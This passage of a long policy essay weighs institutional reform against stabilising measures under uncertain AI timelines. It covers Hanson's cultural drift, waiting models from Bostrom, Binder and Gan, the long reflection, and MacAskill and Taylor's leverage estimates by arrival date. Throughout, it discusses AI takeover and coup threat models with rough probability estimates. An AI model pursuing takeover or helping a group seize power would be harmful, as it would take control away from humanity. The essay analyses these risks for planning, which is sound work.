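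This approach is attractive because it doesn't depend much on a forecast. Backups help whether transformative AI comes in 2030 or 2060, and some of the work takes only months. Demand for it is also growing. Elon University's *Building Human Resilience for the Age of AI* (2026) reports that the vast majority of surveyed experts wanted leaders to build such defences together, starting with institutions. But Kapoor and colleagues have only just founded an organisation to study these questions, and so far they offer a research agenda with little evidence about which reforms work. Resilience would also protect much less against an AI takeover than against criminals, since a superintelligence could look for weaknesses the defenders had missed.

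### Hanson's theory of cultural drift

Robin Hanson thinks the root problem is the values of the people who run institutions. His theory starts from the idea that humans succeed mainly by copying one another. Over thousands of years, groups with useful habits grew and others copied them, while groups with harmful habits shrank or disappeared. Useful customs could therefore spread even if no one understood why they worked.

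This process needs enough different cultures to choose between and enough pressure to weed out the bad ones. Both have to keep pace with changes in the environment and with random changes in the cultures themselves. In a passage quoted in Nothing Human's *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, Hanson argues that all of these conditions have worsened:

- **Variety.** Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures merged into a few hundred national ones, and then into a single elite culture that spans the world.
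- **Selection.** Wealth, health and peace mean that cultures hardly ever die out. The main pressure left is differences in birth rates, which take centuries to have their effect.
- **Speed.** The world economy has been doubling in less than 20 years, while activists push through large cultural changes for reasons that have little to do with whether those changes help a society survive.

Hanson thinks technology still evolves well despite cultural drift, because people can try out a new phone or business method individually. It is harder to depart alone from norms about marriage, schooling and child-rearing. A couple who want to marry at 20 and have six children will struggle if employers, universities and their friends all assume they won't. He regards falling birth rates as the clearest symptom of drift, and they are the basis for his forecast that innovation will halt.

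On Overcoming Bias, Hanson says he would prefer that people steer cultural change deliberately instead of leaving it to accident. They would first have to learn how to measure and manage culture, perhaps by starting with companies, which often lose their value when their cultures decay. They would then need more competent government, possibly through futarchy, in which voters choose the goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. Finally, they would have to value their society's long-run survival enough to give the new government that goal. Hanson thinks this change of values is the hardest step, so he suggests substitute goals that people might like better, such as getting a million people living in space sooner.

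If the mainstream can't change, the alternative is to leave it. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson compares the choice to being on a cruise ship heading for an iceberg, where a passenger can try to persuade the officers to turn or take a lifeboat with "a few ragtag fanatics". He doubts he could do either. Changing the mainstream would require a coalition of elites prestigious enough to move world culture, and leaving would mean joining an insular group with many children and persuading it to accept him as a loyal member.

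### Whose problem is drift?

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a forum post, asks for whom cultural drift is a problem. If liberal societies die out and the Amish replace them, selection has worked as it should. Hanson wants people to look at their culture from outside, yet the losses he fears, such as liberal values, matter mainly to people inside it. He replied that people do value those things and need the outside view to notice the threat, and that the collapse of such a global culture would probably do damage everywhere. His reply answers the question, but it makes his case a defence of particular values, so people who don't share those values can reject it.

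Hanson's remedy could also undermine his aim, because a government that pursued survival above all might abandon the liberal values he hoped to save. Nothing Human suggests that his reasoning may be circular, since he wants to protect cherished parts of modern culture from natural selection, while his theory blames the decline on people who resist selection.

The theory is also hard to test. Birth rates have fallen in countries as different as Iran, Italy and South Korea. This could be because a single world culture has gone wrong, or because contraception, schooling and city life have similar effects everywhere. Culture is also hard to steer deliberately. Nothing Human points out that most attempts by nation states to engineer it have failed, often with terrifying consequences.

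Even if Hanson is right, the natural correction would come far too late to help with AI. There are about 400,000 Amish in North America, and their numbers double roughly every 20 years. At that rate, they would need almost 300 years to reach eight billion, assuming their children stayed and their customs didn't change.

AI might end the drift much sooner. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson argues that most people oppose letting markets govern their families but seem happy to let markets govern AI. AI systems with many different cultures could then compete for work, and owners would copy the successful ones and drop the rest. That would restore both variety and selection. He thinks people who love AI too much could prevent this by giving it rights that protect it from competition, and people who fear it could do so by passing laws that require it to share human values.

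This solution preserves cultural evolution by having AI cultures evolve in place of human ones. The most competitive AI cultures might be those that devoted no resources to humans, which the laws Hanson wants to avoid are meant to prevent. Someone worried that liberal societies will die out gains little if they are replaced by AI systems that don't value liberalism.

### How long deep change takes

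Past reforms give a rough idea of what the calendar allows. The table counts years from a public starting point to a definite effect.

| Change | Starting point | Effect | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for American women | Seneca Falls convention, 1848 | Constitutional amendment, 1920 | 72 |
| American smoking | Surgeon General's report, 1964 | Share of adults who smoke falls by half, about 2005 | 41 |
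| American opinion on same-sex marriage | 27% support, 1996 | Majority support, 2011 | 15 |
| Finland's Committee for the Future | Temporary committee, 1993 | Permanent committee, 2000 | 7 |
| Irish abortion law | Citizens' assembly, 2016 | Referendum removes the ban, 2018 | 2 |
| Japan's constitution | Occupation draft, February 1946 | In force, May 1947 | 1¼ |
| Bank of England's control of interest rates | Announcement, May 1997 | Law in force, June 1998 | 1 |
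| West Germany's constitution | Drafting council meets, September 1948 | In force, May 1949 | ¾ |

Looking only at successful reforms makes institutional change seem faster than it is. In 1911, Britain's parliament declared its intention to replace the House of Lords with a chamber based on popular choice, but the public still doesn't elect members of the Lords. That is discouraging for anyone who wants a new upper house to represent future generations.

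The two post-war constitutions were written and adopted quickly because defeat had removed the people who would normally have blocked them. A small team of American officials drafted Japan's in about a week, and the Japanese parliament then amended it. In West Germany, a council of 65 delegates could start from the Weimar constitution of 1919 and knew where it had failed. Attitudes changed much more slowly. In a 1959 survey, ten years after the new constitution took effect, only 7% of West Germans named their political institutions as something they were proud of, compared with 85% of Americans.

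The Bank of England's independence shows that lasting reform doesn't require a catastrophe. Five days after winning an election, a government with a large majority gave the Bank control of interest rates, which ministers had been tempted to cut before elections. The government could begin without anyone else's consent, and other countries had already tested the idea.

The final stage of a reform can be quick once supporters have spent a generation preparing for it. Opinion on same-sex marriage moved fast because many Americans found out that a friend or relative was gay, and because accepting the change required no sacrifice from most of them. But a couple in Minnesota had gone to court for the right to marry in 1970, 45 years before the Supreme Court granted it nationwide. Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion also came after decades of campaigning against a constitutional ban adopted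 in 1983.

Laws can help change attitudes, as John and MacAskill hope, though perhaps not directly. One study they cite followed Americans before and after the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling on same-sex marriage. The ruling changed what people thought others believed, but not their own opinions. Smoking is harder to change than attitudes to same-sex marriage because tobacco is addictive and companies spent heavily to defend it. Hanson's programme is more like reducing smoking, since it would involve changing how long people study, when they marry and how many children they have.

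### Does AI speed up reform, or only the need for it?

AI can speed up parts of a reform. Suppose a reform takes ten years: two for research and drafting, three to win agreement and five for officials to change their habits. If AI made the research and drafting ten times faster, the total would fall only to 8.2 years. If it also halved the time needed to win agreement, the total would be 6.7 years. Most of that time would be spent changing habits, as in Wales.

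By making paperwork easy to produce, AI could even weaken some reforms. A posterity impact statement works partly because a ministry has to spend time thinking about later effects. An official who can generate 80 plausible pages in a minute may comply without considering those effects. Opposition parties could use AI to find the errors just as quickly, so the outcome depends largely on whether anyone has the power to act on what they find.

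Better advice also doesn't settle who should give way. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue against expecting artificial general intelligence to bring a "truly post-human bureaucracy". People who would lose money or power under a reform will still object after a machine has explained the reform's benefits.

AI could speed up reform more by causing a crisis than by helping with drafting and analysis. A frightening accident might persuade legislators to drop objections that would otherwise last for years, much as a recession helped bring about Finland's committee. But crises also help leaders who want fewer limits on their power, and a rushed constitution could be a bad one, which could then be locked in. Reformers have a better chance if they finish the draft and build support before a crisis. So far, AI has more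 clearly increased the need for reform than the speed of reform. None of the delays in Wales or at the UN came from a shortage of drafting or analysis.

### What fits in 3, 10 and 25 years

The last column gives the chance that a reform finished on schedule would come before transformative AI, interpolated from the figures in Ord's forecast.

| Time available | Reforms that could take effect | Chance of finishing before AI |
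|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Research offices, impact statements, a temporary citizens' assembly, moving one power to an independent body | About 90% |
| 10 years | A permanent assembly, a commissioner who can go to court, a constitutional limit with wide support, new habits in parts of the civil service | A little under 60% |
| 25 years | New habits across government, a norm that already has an organised movement behind it, perhaps a weak second chamber | About a third |

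Three years is enough for a reform that one government can adopt with its existing majority, especially if another country has tested it. Such reforms can have deep effects, as the Bank of England's did, but a later government can usually reverse them. The research institutes and impact statements that John and MacAskill propose fit this timeframe most easily. A futures assembly could meet within three years, but it would need longer to build a reputation strong enough that governments would be reluctant to ignore it.

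Reforms that need opponents' consent are among those that take about ten years, and some will fail. If Kokotajlo's shorter timeline is right, a ten-year reform would probably finish too late. A new limit on leaders' power is one of the few ten-year reforms that might work as soon as it became law, because courts could enforce it before attitudes changed, provided officials obeyed the courts.

Over 25 years, the people in charge change as well as the rules. Officials who joined the Welsh civil service under the 2015 act will be running it by 2040, and children who grow up with a norm will have become voters. Even so, a movement that starts from almost nothing today would need to move as fast as the quickest part of the same-sex marriage campaign, without the decades of preparation that came before it. Hanson's change of values has no movement behind it yet, so it would probably take more than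 25 years. His experiments with company culture would fit within that time and could begin now.

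## Does stabilising first lower existential risk more than reforming first?

On Ord's forecast, a ten-year reform has a little under a 60% chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives. Governments could improve those odds by slowing AI down, but the world would spend longer exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how much risk these dangers add each year and how much safer the reform would make the arrival of AI.

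### A model of waiting

Suppose the world waits T years before the transition to superintelligence. The state risk is s per year. The transition itself goes catastrophically wrong with probability p(T), which depends on how long people have had to prepare. The chance of coming through both is:

e^(−sT) × (1 − p(T))

The first part is the chance of surviving the wait, and the second is the chance of surviving the transition. The logarithm of the whole expression is −sT + ln(1 − p(T)). Each extra year lowers the first term by s. It raises the second by roughly the year's fall in transition risk divided by 1 − p(T). Another year of waiting therefore helps only while:

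yearly fall in transition risk ÷ chance of surviving the transition > s

For example, suppose that waiting ten years for reform would cut transition risk from 10% to 8%. Without the wait, the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe is 90.0%. The table shows the chance with the wait, for three assumed levels of state risk.

| Yearly state risk | Chance of surviving the ten years | Chance of coming through |
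|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 91.1% |
| 0.2% | 98.0% | 90.2% |
| 0.4% | 96.1% | 88.4% |

The break-even point is about 0.22% a year. In *The Precipice*, Ord put total existential risk this century at about one in six and the risk from unaligned AI at about one in ten. That leaves roughly 7% for everything else, or a little under 0.08% a year if the risk is even across the century. On those figures the wait is worth it. (The yearly chance of a nuclear war is probably much higher, but many nuclear wars would leave enough survivors to rebuild.)

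State risk could rise during the wait, though. AI short of superintelligence might still help terrorists make biological weapons or push rival powers towards war. If such AI tripled the yearly risk, waiting would do slightly more harm than good.

### Which job should come first?

Stabilising lowers state risk (s), and reform lowers transition risk (p). A cut in state risk protects people in every year that follows, while a cut in transition risk protects them only when the transition comes. This favours doing the quicker job first.

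Suppose that superintelligence will arrive in exactly ten years and that the same people must do both the stabilising and the reform. Suppose also that state risk is 0.3% a year, that one year of stabilising work would halve it, and that nine years of reform would cut transition risk from 10% to 8%.

| Plan | Chance of coming through |
|---|---|
| No wait | 90.0% |
| Stabilise, then reform | 90.5% |
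| Reform, then stabilise | 89.3% |
| Stabilise, but never reform | 88.5% |

Only the first of the three ten-year plans is better than going ahead immediately. Reforming first leaves the world exposed to the full state risk for the whole decade. Stabilising without reforming makes the wait safer but leaves institutions no better at the end of it.

Stabilising first loses its advantage if it makes reform much less likely. Assuming that reform would be certain if it came first, stabilising first is still better on these numbers if the chance of reform following is at least 38%. If reform could cut transition risk from 10% to 4%, that chance would have to be at least about 79%. So people who expect a lot from reform have the most reason to worry that quick fixes will replace it.

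### How long would it pay to wait?

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the transition risk of launching superintelligence against the background extinction risk of waiting. It assumes that transition risk falls by a constant percentage each year. If it falls by 10% a year and background risk is 0.1% a year, humanity should launch once transition risk is down to about 1%. Binder also shows that if background risk stays constant, launching at some point is better than never launching, however dangerous the launch, because never launching makes eventual extinction certain.

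Individual governments might accept much more risk than humanity should. On the same assumptions, a government that believes it has a 1% yearly chance of being destroyed would launch once transition risk fell to about 9%. Binder therefore warns that publishing a safety technique could sometimes increase existential risk. For instance, if the technique cut transition risk from 12% to 8%, that government might launch immediately, even though humanity would be better off waiting.

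In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each extra year of alignment research would cut this by about one percentage point. He concluded that delay would reduce total risk unless other risks added more than about 1% a year. Under the rule above, the limit is 2%, because the one-point fall is divided by the 50% chance of surviving. Both figures are far above the 0.08% implied by Ord's estimates. McAleese called his numbers very uncertain, and the case for delay depends heavily on them. His assumed yearly gain from alignment research is five times the gain from reform in the first example.

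The most prominent recent argument for a short wait is Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Bostrom asks what would be best for people already alive, so he counts deaths from ordinary causes in the meantime as a harm of waiting. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average (a yearly death rate of 2.5%), and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching gives people longer lives on average unless it has more than a 97% chance of killing everyone. If AI medicine added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

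Bostrom then assumes that people can wait while the technology becomes safer. The table compares his result with the same calculation for human extinction. Both columns assume that transition risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% of its current level each year.

| | People alive today (Bostrom) | Survival of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of waiting | 2.5% chance of dying | 0.1% chance of extinction |
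| Transition risk at which to launch | About 19% | About 1% |
| Best wait | 8 months | 29 years |

Almost all of the difference comes from the first row. A death from cancer counts fully in Bostrom's calculation but doesn't threaten humanity's survival. He doesn't claim to settle the matter. According to a note at the start of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he had planned to analyse existential risk too, but left it for future work that might never happen. Critics have still objected strongly to the paper. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls its support for faster development "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

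In Bostrom's model, the optimal delay before launch is longest when safety improves at a moderate pace. With an initial risk of 50%, it is best to launch immediately if the risk falls by 1% a year, after 9.4 years if it falls by 10% a year, and after 1.7 years if it falls by 90% a year. Waiting achieves too little when progress is very slow, while a short wait removes most of the risk when progress is very fast. Discounting the future can lengthen the optimal delay because the centuries of extra life after a successful launch count for less. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, a 3% discount rate raises the delay from 8 months to 2.6 years.

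Attitudes to risk also matter. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who can choose faster growth but only with a higher chance of extinction. How much risk the planner accepts depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, which is η in the Ramsey rule. If η is above 1, the planner accepts very little extinction risk, however fast the growth, but accepts much more if η is 1 or below.

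### Can speed be safer than delay?

All of these models have a single dangerous transition. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, look at technology as a whole and argue that faster progress often lowers existential risk. If each level of technology carries its own yearly risk, total risk depends on how long the world spends at each level, so moving through the dangerous levels faster reduces it. If the world stopped at today's level forever, the yearly risk would persist and a catastrophe would eventually be certain. Richer societies can also afford to spend more on safety.

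In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. This is a good argument against stabilising the world indefinitely, but a weaker one against pausing for a few years before one unusually dangerous step. They accept that if each risky experiment is equally dangerous whenever it happens, doing it sooner makes no difference to long-run survival.

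They also give an example in which faster technological growth removes any chance of survival. In it, yearly risk equals the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks with calendar time, as 1/(1 + t)². If technology grows in proportion to the square root of 1 + t, total risk is finite and humanity may survive, but if it grows in proportion to (1 + t)^1.5, total risk is infinite and a catastrophe is certain. Deep reform resembles this safety factor, because officials in Wales or Finland don't change their habits any faster when AI companies release better models.

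### What is the extra time for?

Wei Dai, who has written for many years about AI and philosophy, thinks humanity is lucky that current AI systems aren't better at long-term planning. He asks how people are using this reprieve, and what use of it would lead to a good long-term outcome. He says he doesn't know. Besides AI takeover, he worries that people could gradually lose their values, or that AI could become good at persuasion while staying bad at philosophy.

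Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows how much the answer matters. He applies the distinction between state and transition risk to the development of AI itself. Having a powerful model in the world is dangerous every month, and training a stronger one adds danger with each gain in ability. A pause stops the second kind of danger but not the first. The value of another month is therefore:

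safety knowledge gained × danger still ahead − danger of standing still

If safety research achieves nothing, the first part is zero and the pause only adds risk.

In Gan's main scenario, going at full speed from the automated coder to AI that outdoes top experts at virtually everything takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. At the start, each month of pause removes about 8% of the total danger if safety research keeps its usual 5% of the company's computing power, and about 18% if it also gets the 50% that normally goes to making models more capable. A 12-month pause of the second kind at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. By month 17, even that kind of pause does more harm than good, because the existing model is already dangerous and little development remains to protect.

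These figures come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces the danger. The comparison is still useful because it values a pause for the safety research done during it. A company that stopped training new models and used the spare chips to serve customers would learn much less than one that gave them to its safety team.

Gan and Bostrom differ on when to pause. Bostrom recommends moving quickly until AGI exists, then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. He expects safety to improve fastest then, because researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. In Gan's main scenario, the best time to pause is the start of the period. Gan also tries a case in which safety research triples in productivity as models improve, and half of what researchers learn early on later becomes useless. In that case,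 the best time to begin moves to about month 9, but waiting until then lowers the final risk only from 30% to 27%.

If Bostrom is right about the timing, the most valuable pause would be too short for most deep reforms. A government could test a model or negotiate inspections in six months, but it would need to finish any slower reforms before the pause began.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, from Kokotajlo's group, proposes a longer pause, with a temporary halt to frontier research by the United States and China, according to Semafor. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an 80,000 Hours podcast on the plan, describe about a decade of slower and more open development, used to solve alignment, share the benefits of AI and keep power from concentrating in a few hands. This partly answers Dai, and a decade is long enough for some reforms that a six-month pause would rule out. But the plan also requires two rivals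 to keep an agreement for years while each suspects the other of cheating.

### The quality of the future that survives

In the waiting model, every future without an existential catastrophe is equally good. A permanent worldwide dictatorship counts as a catastrophe, but a world that lasts for millions of years with half the freedom or happiness it could have had may count as a success.

This omission can reverse the answer. In the first example, with state risk at 0.4% a year, ten years of reform lowered the chance of survival from 90.0% to 88.4%. Reforming first would still be better if it made the surviving future more than about 2% better on average. The same reasoning applies to stabilising measures that do harm. A government that prevented engineered pandemics by putting everyone under constant, permanent surveillance might raise the chance of survival and still leave a worse future.

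The model also assumes that somebody can choose T. A company that pauses may lose its lead, and Bostrom lists many other ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to military projects or less careful countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI abilities jump when the pause ends. A temporary pause could also become permanent if another delay seems sensible each time the launch date arrives. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water.

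### Security first, reflection later

Ord's long-term strategy for humanity has three phases. The first is to reach existential security, where existential risk is low and stays low. The second is a long reflection, in which people work out what kind of future would be best. Humanity would start to achieve its potential only in the third.

The passages from *The Precipice* in *What is existential security* explain that a low risk isn't enough if it stays constant. At 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If the risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, there would be a better than 90% chance of never suffering a catastrophe. Temporary measures could bring the risk down to 1%, but keeping it falling would take lasting institutions. Ord therefore divides the first phase into "preserving" humanity's potential by dealing with immediate dangers and "protecting"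 it with lasting safeguards. He thinks people can work on both at once, so in his sequence reform doesn't have to wait until every immediate danger has gone.

In interviews collected in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), MacAskill imagines ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable. Since humanity might last for billions of years, he compares this to a person thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career. He would have AI systems supply arguments while people made the judgements, at least at first. He thinks it would be reckless to tell a superintelligence to work out what is right and then do it, because that would leave few options open.

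Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, objects that ordinary life keeps making irreversible changes. People's choices about where to live, what to buy and how to raise their children add up within a few decades to a society that nobody could practically change back. Preventing all irreversible change for centuries would take a far more intrusive world government than preventing nuclear war, which means stopping a few exceptional events. Hanson adds that people would grow used to a static world and might come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a broad consensus, a small group could then keep it going forever.

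One reply is that the reflection could postpone only a short list of decisions, such as settling other star systems or giving one body permanent control of all armies, while fashions, businesses and families went on changing. This would take much less coordination than Hanson describes. It doesn't fully answer him, because values would keep drifting during the wait, and the people who finally decided might not care about what their ancestors had hoped to protect. But Hanson's work on cultural drift treats unguided change as dangerous too, so leaving everything to local choices isn't safe even on his view.

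Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, thinks the phases are in an impossible order. Ending the risk of nuclear war might take a world government or a single power with all the weapons, and the reflection is meant to settle questions like whether to create one. So people would have to make some of the most important choices before they had time to reflect on them. Anyone who expected a large reward for settling the galaxy first would also have a reason to break the agreement. Stocker thinks the best counter-argument is that powerful computers could make the reflection very short, perhaps a few days. But he points out that people would still have to build those computers safely, and might make irreversible mistakes in the process.

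Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, questions the assumption that later generations will be well placed to decide. Leaving every difficult question to careful and compassionate people helps most if they end up in control, but in that case they would probably avoid most bad futures anyway. The greater danger is that such people never get control.

Stocker and Gloor make the stronger argument. People can't put off every important choice until the world is safe, because some of those choices decide who will be in charge by then. But people can still prefer stabilising measures that let later generations choose differently. An inspection treaty that expires after ten years leaves them more room to do so than a permanent world police force, even if both prevent the same war.

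### Do quick fixes buy time for reform or remove the pressure for it?

A quick fix can give reformers the time they need. In 1981, the main US Social Security fund was running out of money, and Congress let it borrow from the disability and hospital funds until the end of 1982. The loans kept pensions paid until mid-1983. Meanwhile, a bipartisan commission worked out most of a compromise. The law that President Reagan signed in April 1983 also raised the retirement age from 65 to 67, in small steps ending in 2027.

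Quick fixes can also take the place of reform for years. In 1997, Congress adopted a formula to limit what Medicare pays doctors. The formula soon required steep cuts, so Congress overrode it 17 times between 2003 and 2014 and replaced it only in 2015. The overrides' expiry dates didn't force reform because passing another override was easier than agreeing on a replacement. The Social Security loans couldn't continue in the same way because the other funds had limited money to lend.

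Arms control offers evidence for both sides. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. In August they signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The improved relations helped lead to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. But public opposition to testing had come largely from fear of radioactive fallout, and it faded once tests moved underground. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. A treaty banning all tests didn't open for signature until 1996, and it still hasn't come into force. The partial ban may not explain all of this delay, because the two sides had already failed to agree on inspections for a full ban.

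A few famous cases suggest that quick fixes are more likely to displace reform when they remove the part of the problem that voters notice, or when politicians can renew them with little difficulty. So few cases can't show how often this happens. AI measures could easily have both features. If companies stopped their models from causing embarrassing accidents, the public might lose interest in who controls the models, although the danger from that control would be no smaller.

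A crisis can help reformers who have already prepared. Between 1886 and 1933, members of Congress made about 150 proposals for protecting bank deposits, and several states tried schemes that failed. In March 1933, after thousands of banks had collapsed, President Roosevelt stopped the panic by closing every bank in the country for several days. Supporters of deposit insurance kept pressing for it after the panic ended, despite Roosevelt's doubts, and Congress created a federal scheme that June. About 4,000 banks suspended business in 1933, while only nine insured banks failed in 1934. Some of this improvement came from the closure of the weakest banks. The federal insurance has lasted for more than 90 years.

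Emergencies help opponents of democracy too. On 28 February 1933, the day after a fire at the German parliament, the government suspended civil liberties by decree, supposedly as a temporary defence against communist violence. The decree stayed in force until 1945.

The think tank IFP makes a similar case for preparing before an AI crisis. It recommends some early work on options for slowing AI, partly because a political backlash could otherwise produce badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres. The same preparation could include a draft law on who may command AI systems in the police and army, so that after an accident legislators would have a better bill to vote on than one the government had written in a hurry.

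## How should effort be divided when nobody knows the date?

Drafting a law in advance costs very little, but most other preparations for AI cost more. No government or foundation can afford all of them, so each has to choose which arrival dates to prepare for. The most likely date may not be the best choice, because extra effort might achieve very little if AI arrived then.

A better way to compare dates is to multiply each date's probability by its leverage, which is how much good a given effort would do if AI arrived then. Suppose a foundation thinks AI is twice as likely to arrive in 2030 as in 2045, but that a grant aimed at the correct date would do three times as much good if that date is 2045. The foundation should then fund work for 2045 first, even though it thinks 2030 is more likely.

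### Arrival in 2027, 2035 or 2045

In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), William MacAskill and Mia Taylor try to estimate leverage for three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They call the paper a rough research note and leave aside how likely each date is.

If automation comes by 2027, one of today's leading American companies will probably get there first. Progress would then probably speed up very suddenly, in a world with no binding international agreements on the technology. If automation comes in 2035 instead, governments and firms will have had a decade to get used to AI, and China will have a substantial chance of leading. If it comes in 2045, the two countries will be about equally likely to lead. Progress after automation would probably be slower too, because whatever had made the AI hard to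 build would also make it hard to improve.

MacAskill and Taylor distinguish work to lower the risk of AI takeover from work to make the future better if takeover doesn't happen, such as preventing coups.

Value of takeover work = fall in takeover risk × value of the future without takeover

Value of work on the future's quality = improvement in that future × chance of avoiding takeover

A better constitution achieves nothing if AI takes over, but preventing takeover also achieves little if a dictator would rule afterwards anyway. MacAskill and Taylor therefore need to estimate how good the future would be without takeover in order to compare takeover work across dates. They assume that nearly all the value lies in futures close to the best possible one, which would score 1, and they multiply the chances of clearing four obstacles. Each chance in the table assumes that takeover has not happened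 and that the rows above have gone well. Taylor's estimate comes first and MacAskill's second.

| Chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding rule by fewer than 20 people | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough power going to people with good enough values | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
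| Avoiding serious failures of moral reflection or bargaining | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| **Value of the future without takeover** | **0.21 / 0.044** | **0.27 / 0.068** | **0.14 / 0.043** |

(Taylor's four figures for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, but this doesn't change the order of the dates.)

Both rank 2035 highest. If AI arrives early, the main danger is that a small group seizes power during a sudden leap in ability. Taylor puts the risk of a coup in a dominant United States at 22% for 2027, 10% for 2035 and 7% for 2045. If AI arrives late, authoritarian governments are likely to have more influence. She puts China's chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage at 10% for 2027, 30% for 2035 and 50% for 2045, and thinks that such a lead would result in extreme concentration of power about half the time.

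MacAskill's totals are much lower mainly because he is stricter about which values count as good. He gives some weight to the view that only people who already lean towards utilitarianism would eventually choose a nearly ideal future. Someone who thinks an ordinary, decent society would already have most of the value could ignore the last two obstacles. Without them, 2035 would still rank first on both sets of estimates, but its total would be less than 10% higher than the worst date's.

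MacAskill and Taylor warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 first. Before doing the calculations, they had thought later dates would probably look better. They consider the method more important than the numbers, which look too fragile to base a budget on.

Still, the estimates show how much more effective work aimed at an earlier date would need to be. On Taylor's figures, work to prevent AI takeover in 2027 must reduce the risk by 29% more than work aimed at 2035 to be equally valuable, and on MacAskill's, by 54% more. If a team could cut the risk by one percentage point for 2035, it would need to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points for 2027.

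MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would manage this. Takeover is probably more likely if AI comes early, and few newcomers would have time to train. Donors are in a different position, because new projects can't usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. A later donor might also be able to hire large numbers of AI researchers to work on safety. The effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with its resources, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At that rate, its resources would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027.

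They conclude that work on preventing AI takeover has the most leverage if AI arrives in 2 to 10 years, with direct work suiting the shorter end of that range and funding the longer end. Work on the quality of the future probably has the most leverage if AI takes more than 10 years, because takeover is then less likely to wipe out the gains. For example, if the chance of avoiding takeover were 60% if AI arrived in 2027 and 80% if it arrived in 2045, the same improvement would be worth a third more in the later case. They don't know whether improvements would be easier to make by then. Reformers would have more knowledge and money, but less influence over AI projects run by governments or Chinese companies.

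The second conclusion doesn't seem to fit every project. Multiplying Taylor's coup risks by her chances of American dominance gives a risk of about 19% for 2027 and 2.5% for 2045. Cutting that risk by a tenth would do over seven times as much good with the 2027 date as with the 2045 date, and a lower risk of takeover in 2045 is unlikely to make up the difference. Limits on who may command powerful AI probably belong with the urgent work.

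The likelihood of each date has also shifted since January. The AI Futures Project now expects a similar milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, in 2027. If its forecasters are right, 2027 is many times more likely than 2045, and this difference in likelihood matters far more than any difference in the bottom row of the table.

### The case for preparing for early arrival first

Few people are preparing for early arrival, so each extra person can make more of a difference. Planners also know much more about the world of 2028 than that of 2045, including which companies are likely to lead, roughly how their systems will work and who will be in office. Most importantly, preparation for a 2028 arrival has to happen before then. If AI turns out to be late, people who prepared for early arrival can move to other problems, and as the Forethought note points out, they will have built a research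 community.

Postponing slower work does less harm than postponing urgent work, but it still does some. If a government delayed all its ten-year projects by five years to concentrate on emergencies, the chance that such a project finishes before transformative AI would fall, on Ord's forecast, from a little under 60% to about 45%. The project would therefore keep roughly three-quarters of its expected value, even if AI would make it worthless. Emergency preparations delayed by five years would not be ready in the futures they were meant for. This is a good reason to do urgent work first when the two kinds compete for the same people, but not to stop slow work that needs different people or would be hard to restart.

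Ord accepts that AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, and that this sometimes matters more than the chance of finishing too late. In his Forethought essay on broad timelines, he recommends that society put somewhat more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify. He thinks governments, universities and civil society do far too little of this hedging, but he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have moved from hedging to betting on early arrival.

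Ord also warns ministers against choosing whichever plausible date suits them. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't. Ministers can't wait for certainty either, because it will probably come too late for anything except crude measures.

Planning for late arrival means planning for a different world. Nine years before Ord wrote, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, didn't exist. By 2035, today's leading AI companies may have collapsed, and China may have its own advanced chip industry, helped along by American export controls. High unemployment could have made strict regulation popular. Ord draws some practical advice from this:

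- Be more open to policies that would be politically impossible today.
- Rely less on plans tailored to current companies and technology.
- Be less willing to compromise your values to please whoever is in charge now.
- Avoid claims that would discredit you if AI came late.

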